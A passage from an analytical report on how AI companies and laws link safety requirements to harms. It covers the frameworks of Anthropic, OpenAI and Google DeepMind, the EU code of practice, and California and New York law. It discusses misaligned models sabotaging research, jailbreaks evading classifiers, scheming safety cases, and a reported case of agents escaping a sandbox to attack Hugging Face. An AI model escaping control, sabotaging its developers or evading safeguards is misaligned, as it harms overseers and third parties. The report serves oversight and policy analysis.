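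Historical comparisons don't help much, because industries have often adopted safety cases after a disaster. Britain's nuclear industry did so in 1965, after the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. The offshore oil industry followed in 1992, four years after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform led to 167 deaths. People usually change equipment, training and management after a disaster too, so if accidents then became rarer, it would be hard to tell how much the safety cases contributed.

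An experiment would be harder still. Ideally, two teams would build the same system, one with a safety case and one without, but few managers would pay for that. Companies also publish few of their safety cases and often cannot share their data. For systems that are already fairly safe, researchers might have to wait decades for enough accidents to compare.

The comparison also has to include what else the money could buy. A company that spends less on its safety case can spend more on inspections, or on meeting a detailed standard that tells engineers exactly what to do. Some researchers prefer such standards. But Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that hardly anyone has measured how well most other safety activities work either, so the lack of evidence for safety cases is not a reason to prefer the alternatives.

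The Nimrod inquiry showed that a bad safety case can mislead the people who rely on it. It also concluded that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident, and Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. But this is an informed judgement about a single accident, and it doesn't show how often a competent safety case would find something that other methods had missed.

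Habli, Alexander and Hawkins want researchers to study how safety cases change what engineers do, and to test rival explanations, including unfavourable ones. For instance, engineers may understand their system better because they write the argument by hand. Researchers often treat this manual work as a weakness and try to automate it, which could remove much of the benefit.

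## How AI companies connect safeguards to threats

An assessor reading a railway's hazard log looks for which hazards it lists, which safeguards address each one, and why those safeguards should work. An auditor can look for the same things in a frontier safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all name their main hazards and attach safeguards to them. They are less consistent about explaining why the safeguards should work, and they leave themselves more room to change their approach than a railway supplier would have.

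### Anthropic's four thresholds

The core of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a table with a row for each of four capability thresholds. Each row gives Anthropic's own plan and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest on 2 December.

| Threshold | Anthropic's plan | Recommendation for the industry |
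|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons: a model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds | Keep or improve current protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons: a model replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would need | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make a similar argument to a higher standard, covering well-funded attackers |
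| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: a widely trusted model could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that models will not commit such sabotage |
| Automated research: models replace or dramatically speed up top research teams | Research stronger security, log and analyse all critical AI development, test models' behaviour, and improve the search for weaknesses | Make a strong argument covering users, thieves, company insiders and the models themselves |

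"Misaligned" here means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The table has no row for cyberattacks, although OpenAI tracks them as a main category.

### Following one row

The first row concerns someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree who uses a model to make or obtain a weapon and then deploys it. The industry column lists two ways the person could get the model's help, through the company's products or through stolen model weights, which are the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model.

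Anthropic's safeguards match these routes fairly well. Classifiers block dangerous exchanges in the product. Some trusted users are exempt from the classifiers, so access controls limit who gets an exemption. Attackers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the safeguards, so Anthropic searches for them itself, pays outsiders to report them and gathers intelligence about new ones. Security controls make the model's weights harder to steal.

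The table does not give a reason for each safeguard, so readers have to work out most of these pairings themselves. Part of the standard is that the classifiers must be at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic used. An auditor could use that to detect a decline, but it doesn't show that the first classifiers were good enough. The row also doesn't specify which conversations the classifiers must cover. This matters because they did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

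In the row on novel weapons, the industry column probably calls for security close to "SL4", a level that the research organisation RAND devised for resisting highly capable state hackers. Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as those in the first row. In a hazard log, this would be an open item because the recommended safeguard is stronger than the one the company has promised.

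One of the links under automated research is hard to follow. Anthropic planned to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* show that this goal was about classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic expects automated research to make every other threat develop faster, which could plausibly explain the link, but the table does not connect that concern to this plan.

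### Why the industry column is not a promise

Anthropic expects to carry out its own plan whatever other companies do, but it does not promise the same for the measures it lists for the whole industry. An earlier version of its policy committed the company to keeping its models' risk acceptable regardless of competitors. Anthropic now argues that this could backfire. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet.

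The recommendations bind Anthropic in two situations once it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic must at least match their overall efforts to reduce risk, delaying if necessary. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

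Parts of Anthropic's own plan come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that the company publicly grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

This division affects what outsiders check. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The policy expressly excludes substantive outcomes from this review. A separate outside review of Anthropic's risk analysis covers adequacy. That second review is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests it, or if the analysis covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information.

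### Risk Reports

Anthropic gives most of its reasons in Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months. For each threat, it must explain how a model could cause the harm, what the evidence shows about each relevant model, which safeguards are in place and how well they work. It must then assess the remaining risk and discuss whether it has crossed the threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the industry standard for that threat. The policy also requires it to explain how it chose the threats and to discuss whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

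Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under this system. It rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risks from sabotage and non-novel weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty.

The only current safeguard against novel weapons in the summary was continued monitoring of what the models could do. Monitoring doesn't stop anyone from making a weapon, so Anthropic's case depended on its judgement that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not yet give the necessary help. If monitoring showed that this had changed, the company could add classifiers and other measures, but the report mentioned these only as a possibility.

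*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that another part of the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. METR could make this criticism because Anthropic had published its reasoning from the evidence to the rating.

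The misalignment section in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a clearer structure, with eight numbered claims, some divided into smaller ones, much like the goals in a GSN diagram. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic argues for this claim, which is an improvement on the level-crossing argument, where it was assumed without support that the log listed every cause. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the report, describes the sections on automated research and weapons as less formalised.

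The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with claim 7 in a review titled *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's report covers eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of future models or escaping with its own weights. Mowshowitz thinks the list is useful but doubts that anyone can learn much about unexpected dangers by ruling out eight chosen in advance. He also notes, as Anthropic acknowledges, that many of the other claims fail if the models do have strong covert abilities, contrary to claim 1. The brake engineers had the same problem with two systems that shared a power supply.

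Another problem is the risk scale. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone has a strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium" risk. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from very low to low in August, but nobody outside the company can tell how large the increase is. At the level crossing, by contrast, anyone could compare a change in the hazard rate with the limit.

### The same hazard at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

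OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold and a more serious Critical one. OpenAI also lists research categories, where it considers severe harm possible but is still developing the threat models.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels" for a similar purpose. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company policies, reports in its summary *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* that an internal body must approve a safety case before the company can deploy a model broadly.

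All three frameworks cover help with chemical and biological weapons for people who are not experts or have few resources.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | People with basic technical backgrounds get significant help with chemical or biological weapons | Novices get meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | People with limited resources get help to cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
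| Safeguards | Classifiers, access controls, searches for jailbreaks, security controls | Security controls, plus safeguards against misuse if the model leaves the company | Security and deployment measures for the capability level |
| Where the reasons are | In outline in the industry column, in detail in Risk Reports | Next to the threshold, and in a report on whether the safeguards are sufficient | In the safety case |
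| Who accepts the argument | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also the board and the trust | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| Allowance for competitors | No unconditional commitment to the industry column | May adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly |

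The hazards overlap but are not identical. OpenAI's High threshold covers known threats, and its Critical threshold covers more dangerous ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the second version, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified its safeguards for Critical abilities. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of any model with these abilities until those safeguards exist, but this requirement gives an auditor nothing to test in advance.

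The post also points out that cybersecurity is the only one of OpenAI's categories that triggers safeguards against misalignment. This makes sense if the worry is that a model might hack its way out of the company's control. But a model that writes much of a company's research code might be able to sabotage that research without exceptional hacking skills. Anthropic avoids this problem by treating misalignment as a threat in its own right.

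Google DeepMind's use of a safety case comes closest to engineering practice, because the company has to argue from its safeguards to a conclusion about risk. Outsiders still depend on the company's verdict. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April update, considers the update an improvement overall but finds the new governance section thin. The reviewer also criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

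### Tracing the requirements behind GPT-5

A framework shows what a company intends to do. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, by Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, examines whether the evidence about an actual model can be traced back to requirements. It studies the 60-page GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI published in August 2025 to describe how it tested the model and which safeguards it added.

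Two annotators, one with expertise in AI safety and the other in machine learning, collected the card's claims, which included any statement about what the model could or could not do, or about a threat that OpenAI had mitigated. They then worked backwards from each claim to the requirement it seemed to support. A third expert, in requirements and safety-critical systems, helped them agree on the claims, merge similar requirements and settle the meaning of vague terms. They identified 74 claims and 22 implicit requirements.

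Biological and chemical risk was the easiest to trace, with 29 claims supporting a single requirement. The researchers drew the argument for this requirement as a justification diagram, which resembles GSN but has only conclusions, strategies and evidence. Half of the evidence concerned whether OpenAI's safeguards were in place and effective, so a failure of those safeguards could undermine the whole argument. The diagram also separated chemical and biological weapons, which OpenAI had discussed together. Besides the safeguards, the case on chemical weapons had only one assessment against a threshold, while the case on biological weapons had three further lines of argument.

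Other requirements had much less support. The card backed "GPT-5 shall be fair" with the results of one benchmark and never defined fairness. The requirement on languages other than English also had just one supporting claim. On emotional dependence, OpenAI described research it planned to do, and Khuu and colleagues found no evidence that directly supported the requirement. They note that a lawsuit filed the same month alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a 16-year-old to take his own life.

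To understand three of the requirements, a reader needed the Preparedness Framework as well as the card. The card mentioned a test campaign with 12 independent experts but did not name them or explain why. Seven claims each supported the same eight requirements, so if one of those claims was wrong, an auditor would have to recheck all eight.

The study covers one system card, and a count of claims is a poor measure of their quality. The requirements the researchers reconstructed may also be wrong. The one on weapons is that GPT-5 should have little or no biological or chemical capability, but half the evidence concerns safeguards, which restrict the use of a capability without removing it. OpenAI was probably working to the requirement that the safeguards be sufficient. For self-improvement, the researchers wrote that GPT-5 should "maximize" this ability within a defined scope, although OpenAI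 tracks it as a danger. That looks like a misreading, but the researchers would not have had to guess if OpenAI had written the requirement down. They suggest interviewing the people who write system cards.

### Flexible and fixed commitments

Companies have good reasons for not writing every test and safeguard into a framework. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls that future models would need, but Anthropic now considers that approach too rigid. Its best tests changed too often for advance board approval to be practical, and tests chosen early could miss new dangers. One early version also called for a sixfold safety margin in testing. Anthropic later acknowledged that it could not predict a model's abilities well enough to establish such a margin with confidence.

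Thresholds that look precise can be ambiguous too. One test for automated research is whether AI has doubled the rate of progress. This could mean progress in what AI systems can do or growth in researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant the former. If the combined effect of computing power and better algorithms grows ninefold in a normal year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double the rate, because two years of growth would fit into one.

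In July, Anthropic had to clarify further that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. The company wants to detect runaway acceleration, and steady progress is not a strong sign of that.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives another argument for flexibility. It concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. But it also raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

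The main objection is that an outsider cannot tell a breach from a judgement call. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either follow that description or track and report noteworthy changes. It should also try to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. If the company drops a safeguard, discloses this and argues that the risk is about the same, an auditor who disagrees may have found a hazard, but has not clearly found a violation.

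Mowshowitz no longer expects companies to take their thresholds literally. A company would probably rewrite or work around a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and would probably act on a plainly dangerous model even if it was technically below the line. Mowshowitz would prefer companies to honour "if-then" commitments, agreed in advance, even when the result seems silly, because people rushing to release a product are good at finding reasons why a rule shouldn't apply. Companies could still relax a rule on good evidence, but doing so should be much harder when a release is pending.

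A regulator can leave the choice of methods open and still set a firm standard for results. The FAA lets engineers decide how to make brakes safe, but it sets a numerical limit on the probability of losing all of them and doesn't let the manufacturer make the final decision. Anthropic's policy calls for a "strong argument", and the company's own executives normally decide whether the argument is strong enough. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to judge the arguments of all frontier developers.

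A company can also require a result without prescribing the method. Anthropic set a goal for finding jailbreaks by 1 January 2027, to be judged against the findings of its programme that rewards outsiders for reporting them, but didn't specify how staff should reach it. Anthropic reports that it met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the programme's results from April to September. The company made this assessment itself, but an outside reviewer could repeat the comparison.

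The looser commitments are much harder to check, as recent events show. On 19 November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Eleven days later, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The policy requires a delay in some circumstances and allows a voluntary pause in any other circumstances. Readers cannot tell from the policy alone whether this pause was required or voluntary, or whether Anthropic would break a commitment by ending it early.

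## How laws and codes state the objective of each duty

Readers of Anthropic's table often have to work out why a safeguard should reduce a particular threat. A rule-maker can prevent this by stating the aim beside the duty, as the EU's code of practice does in places. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security, divided into measures. It connects duties to aims most closely for security against theft, and most loosely for the safeguards that control what a model does.

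### Two security measures and their objectives

Each entry in Appendix 4 of the code gives an objective and then a measure for achieving it. The first two rows below come from the code, and the last two are invented examples.

| | Tricking employees | Escaping models |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Reduce the risk of social engineering | Reduce the risk of model self-exfiltration |
| Listed measure | Filter email for suspicious attachments, links and other phishing attempts | Put sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines |
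| Possible substitute | A messaging system that outsiders cannot reach | Computers with no outside connection |
| How the measure could miss the objective | The attacker phones the help desk | The sandbox has an open internet connection |

Social engineering means manipulating people into giving away access. Self-exfiltration means a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems. A sandbox is an environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it.

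Measure 6.2 lets a company replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The company must justify the substitute in its Model Report, which goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. For example, instead of filtering email, a company might stop using it for everyone who can access the model weights. An auditor who knows the filter's objective can check whether outsiders can still trick those employees, rather than only recording that the filter is missing.

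The objective "reduce the risk" doesn't specify by how much. Measure 6.1 partly addresses this by requiring the company to specify which kinds of attackers it intends to withstand. These must include outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. A company could test whether it meets this standard by hiring a similar team to try to get in, though the standard is not a probability like the aviation limits.

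The scope of the security duties also follows from their aim. A company need not apply them to a model less capable than one anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

An objective can still be too narrow. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a flawed testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. A better sandbox might have prevented the attack, but its stated objective is to stop models from copying their own weights and does not mention attacks on other companies. The pens in *Gorris v Scott* would likewise have prevented a harm outside their stated objective.

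### Reading every duty by its purpose

Under recital (i), readers should interpret every commitment and measure in light of a broader objective, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The drafters considered this especially important because AI develops quickly. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk comes from the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

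The aim also affects the meaning of "appropriate", a word used throughout the code. The glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. For example, Measure 1.2 requires quick evaluations at "appropriate trigger points" during a model's life. A company might base its triggers only on training compute. If it later connects the model to the internet and lets it run code, no trigger applies, because it has done no further training. But these new tools can make the model more dangerous, so if "appropriate" is read in light of the code's aim, those triggers were not appropriate.

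This makes loopholes harder to exploit but compliance less predictable, since companies cannot be sure which triggers will satisfy the AI Office. Recital (i) also gives every duty the same purpose. It states that the evaluations exist to detect systemic risk, but not which risk each evaluation should detect.

### From four risks to a justification

The code is more specific about the risks themselves. Every company that signs must examine four of them:

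1. **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model enables an attack or accident, for instance by making a weapon much easier to build.
2. **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
3. **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
4. **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

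The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public mental health or democratic processes. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks or manipulation, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic as a signatory, so Anthropic must assess both elsewhere.

For each risk, the company writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. For the four specified risks, it must also define measurable tiers based mainly on what models can do, including at least one its model has not reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case the tests are wrong or the safeguards fail.

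Measure 7.2 requires the company to give its reasons for that decision in the Model Report and to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. Suppose a company argues that its model gives novices no real help with nerve agents because a classifier blocks nearly all dangerous requests. One such condition would be someone publishing a reliable way around the classifier. If that happened, Measure 7.6 would require the company to update its report within a reasonable time.

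This is similar to recording a doubt in a safety case, except that the company writes down in advance what would make it reconsider. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full Model Report up to 15 business days late, but it must provide the justification without delay in an interim report. The weakness is that the company chooses the conditions that would make it reconsider. If it leaves out an inconvenient one, outsiders may not notice, because the public sees at most a summary.

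Measure 1.3 adds separate assessments of adequacy and adherence, both carried out by the company itself. Whenever the company updates its framework, it must record what changed and why. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework, so it can form its own view.

METR's (2025) model framework shows why the adequacy assessment matters. It draws mainly on the code and partly on California's law, but METR cautions that it might not fully comply and does not believe it reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company could copy the framework, follow it fully and pass the adherence assessment, but an honest adequacy assessment should find that it leaves risks too high.

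### Where the code's chain is looser

Measure 5.1 covers safety mitigations, the safeguards that affect what a model does and who can use it. They must be appropriate and able to withstand attempts to get around them. The code lists eight kinds of mitigation as examples, including filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, teaching the model to refuse, and giving access only to vetted users at first. The code doesn't match these examples to the four risks.

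The pairings matter because a safeguard that works well against one risk may do little about another. An output filter can stop a novice from getting instructions for a weapon, but it is much less useful against a model that sabotages its developer's research, since the sabotage may look like ordinary code. Limiting access to vetted customers does nothing about risks inside the company. A few examples do suggest a particular risk. Defending against a model that can subvert its other safeguards, for instance, clearly concerns loss of control.

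Other provisions partly make up for this. The Model Report must describe every safety mitigation, explain how it meets Measure 5.1 and state its limitations. It must also compare the systemic risks when safeguards are in place with what the model could do when testers bring out its full abilities. Under Appendix 3.3, the more a company's decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the company must test it. An auditor could work out from this which safeguard addresses which risk, but nothing expressly requires the company to write the pairings down.

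The drafters probably wanted to leave room for better methods. Security engineers have used encryption and access controls for decades, while developers are still inventing ways to control AI models, which recital (f) encourages. But Appendix 4 shows that a rule can specify the objective and leave the method open. The code could have required safeguards that "reduce the risk of novices obtaining weapons instructions", with filters as the default and a right to substitute another method.

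### California and New York

The US state laws leave more of the reasoning to companies. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, to write, implement and publish a safety framework. According to Latham & Watkins, the framework must explain how the company identifies, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks. It must also describe the company's approach to matters such as national standards, according to the legislative digest published by Plural Policy.

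According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a large developer can be liable for a penalty if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a statement the law prohibits, or fails to comply with its own framework. The analysis does not list a weak framework as grounds for a penalty. A framework that skipped a required topic might count as a missing document, but one that covered every topic with weak safeguards apparently would not.

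Of the two hypothetical companies at the start, California could therefore penalise the one that skipped its chemical weapons tests. It could not use this list against the one that ran all its tests but never checked whether its model could break into computer networks. The second company would also have a problem under the EU code, because it must assess four risks, including cyber offence.

Critics think California's law, SB 53, requires too little. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) it was confident it had complied. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it.

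Supporters see this as a sensible first stage. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who risk entrenching rules that don't work if they act too early and allowing serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices, makes them disclose their evidence and gives officials ways to check it, so that later laws can draw on what the state learns. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favours starting with transparency because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology.

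That is a good argument against prescribing methods, but a weaker one against requiring results. A state could let companies choose their safeguards and still penalise those whose safeguards are plainly inadequate. But someone in government would have to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, and California is still building that expertise.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's version, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she objected to its broad obligations as imposed "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed an amended version that closely tracks California's law, including the revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the amendment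 cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Morrison Foerster's earlier summary, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, mentions lawsuits over reporting failures and false statements. Since the amended text closely follows California's, New York probably also penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks but not for having weak ones. But a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules and might use them to set firmer expectations of what a framework should achieve.

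### The AI Act as a protective law in Germany

The AI Act does not provide for damages, and fines go to the state, so someone who suffers a loss has to seek compensation under another law. In Germany that could be section 823(2) of the Civil Code, if the breached duty protects individuals as well as the public.

The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright* (2025) argues that two of the Act's duties qualify. Developers must have a policy for respecting copyright, including rightholders' opt-outs from data mining, and must publish a summary of their training data. Copyright belongs to individuals, and the Act's preamble says that the summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights.

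The blog's second argument is that private claims help EU law work in practice. The EU's Court of Justice allowed such claims partly for this reason in the *Muñoz* case of 2002. Officials could hardly check every opt-out that a developer ignores, and a right to complain to them doesn't help if they are too busy to act.

One argument against allowing private lawsuits is that these are product safety rules with their own public enforcement, so lawmakers may not have wanted private enforcement as well. The blog replies that the EU's data protection law has much more detailed remedies, yet in 2024 the Court of Justice still let competitors sue over breaches under German competition law. The blog concedes a stronger objection, that the court has no clear criteria. In a recent case against Mercedes-Benz, the court looked for a "direct link" between the company and the claimant, but it is unclear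 exactly what that means. The blog sees such a link between a developer and a rightholder whose opt-out the developer ignored.

The same reasoning is harder to apply to the safety duties in Article 55, which the blog does not discuss. The case for applying it is that systemic risk includes harm to health and safety, and a German court requires only that one of a rule's purposes be to protect individuals. The foundation check in the 1963 building case protected even passers-by. But the Act covers harm that spreads at scale, and the possible victims of a chemical attack are not a defined group like copyright holders. They may also have no link to the developer, since a third party would carry out the attack.

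The type of danger could also decide a case. Someone injured by a weapon that a model helped to build has been harmed by one of the four specified risks. But if one piece of bad medical advice from a chatbot harms someone's health, a court might well hold that the systemic-risk duties were not aimed at isolated mistakes.

Kluwer Copyright Blog explains that even a successful claim under section 823(2) would not entitle copyright holders to a notional licence fee. The blog considers an injunction more useful, but copyright holders can no longer seek one once the developer has removed the work from its training data. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) notes that the opacity of AI also makes it harder to prove causation and damage.

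According to Morrison Foerster's earlier summary, New York's RAISE Act does not let private individuals sue. Steptoe reports that California's SB 53 gives whistleblowers a right to sue over retaliation.

### What regulators can enforce today

As of early December 2026, regulators can enforce the EU and California laws, but not yet New York's.

| Rules | Enforceable from | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
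|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | None directly, though the AI Office uses it to assess companies that rely on it | None of its own |
| SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | California Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
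| RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | New York Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |

The gap in penalties is large. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face an EU fine of up to €600 million.

Following the code helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but the drafters state that this is not conclusive evidence. A company that has not signed the code must still meet the Act's duties by other means. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and order changes (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

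*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The office's evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post and urged the office to be more active.

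California's Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and sued it in November over the Hugging Face attack. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition law and the Civil Code's nuisance provision, not SB 53. Both cited laws apply far beyond AI, and a nuisance claim doesn't require the state to show that OpenAI broke its own framework.

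## Writing a requirement with its harm attached

An AI developer that wants to tie its requirements to harms can borrow methods from both courts and safety engineers. Each method can make up for some of the other's weaknesses.

### Law and engineering compared

| | Courts | Safety engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of reasoning | From a loss back to the purpose of the broken rule | From a hazard forward to a requirement |
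| Who must prove what | The injured person must show that the loss falls within the rule's purpose | The supplier must show, before anyone uses the system, that the requirements control the hazard |
| Side benefits | Give nobody a claim | Can help justify a safeguard, if someone records them |
| Unforeseen harms | Often outside the rule's purpose, though a general duty of care may cover them | No requirement until someone adds the hazard to the log |
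| When a link fails | The claimant loses and the rule stays as it was | The hazard is open again until someone changes the design or the requirement |

The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. An injured person usually loses the case if they cannot establish what a rule was for, whereas a railway supplier cannot open a crossing without showing that its barriers are reliable. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) favour the engineers' approach and would presume a system unsafe until its developer argues convincingly that it is safe. That seems right for AI, because the developer has most of the information.

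A court also doesn't need to ask whether a rule works. The judges in *Gorris v Scott* decided that the pens were meant to stop disease, but nobody had to show that pens of that size stopped it. An engineer has to explain how a safeguard reduces a hazard and supply evidence that it does.

Engineers often don't state whom a requirement protects, or which interests it protects. Both are obvious at a level crossing, but less so for a rule against stealing an AI model, which could protect the public from misuse or the company from competitors. A hazard log also has no equivalent of the general duty of care, which lets a court consider a danger that nobody wrote down.

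### A record for one requirement

The record below is a synthesis of the two methods, not a form taken from a court, a standard or a company.

| Field | What to write | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Who must do what, and where | Both |
| Hazard | The state or event that the duty should prevent or make rarer | Engineering |
| Who is protected | The people, and which of their interests | Law |
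| How the duty reduces the hazard | The steps from compliance to lower risk | Engineering |
| Assumptions | What else must be true for those steps to work | Engineering |
| Evidence | Results for and against the link | Engineering |
| Sign of a broken link | An observation that would show the duty no longer reduces the hazard enough | Engineering |
| Owner | The person who must respond, and how quickly | Engineering |
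| Other purposes served | Further aims and side effects, marked as such | Law |

Companies are most likely to omit the sign of a broken link, because stating it commits them to admitting failure. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) explain why it is needed in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Google DeepMind's safety case argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It relied on the model lacking certain abilities, such as a good understanding of its own situation. But the company was working to add many of the skills behind those abilities, because they make a product more useful. The reviewers wanted the safety case to explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

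The last field uses the Austrian courts' distinction between a secondary purpose and a side effect. Combined benefits like those that justified Porat's railings also go in this field.

### Classifiers against help with biological weapons

The first example concerns a hypothetical company whose model, without safeguards, could help a novice towards a biological weapon. Anthropic disrupted biological misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, according to its *Threat intelligence report* (2026), so the hazard is not purely theoretical.

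*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a similar situation and defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The other figures below are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Duty | The company runs classifiers on every exchange with the model, for every user, including contractors and staff, and blocks those that would help with a biological weapon. |
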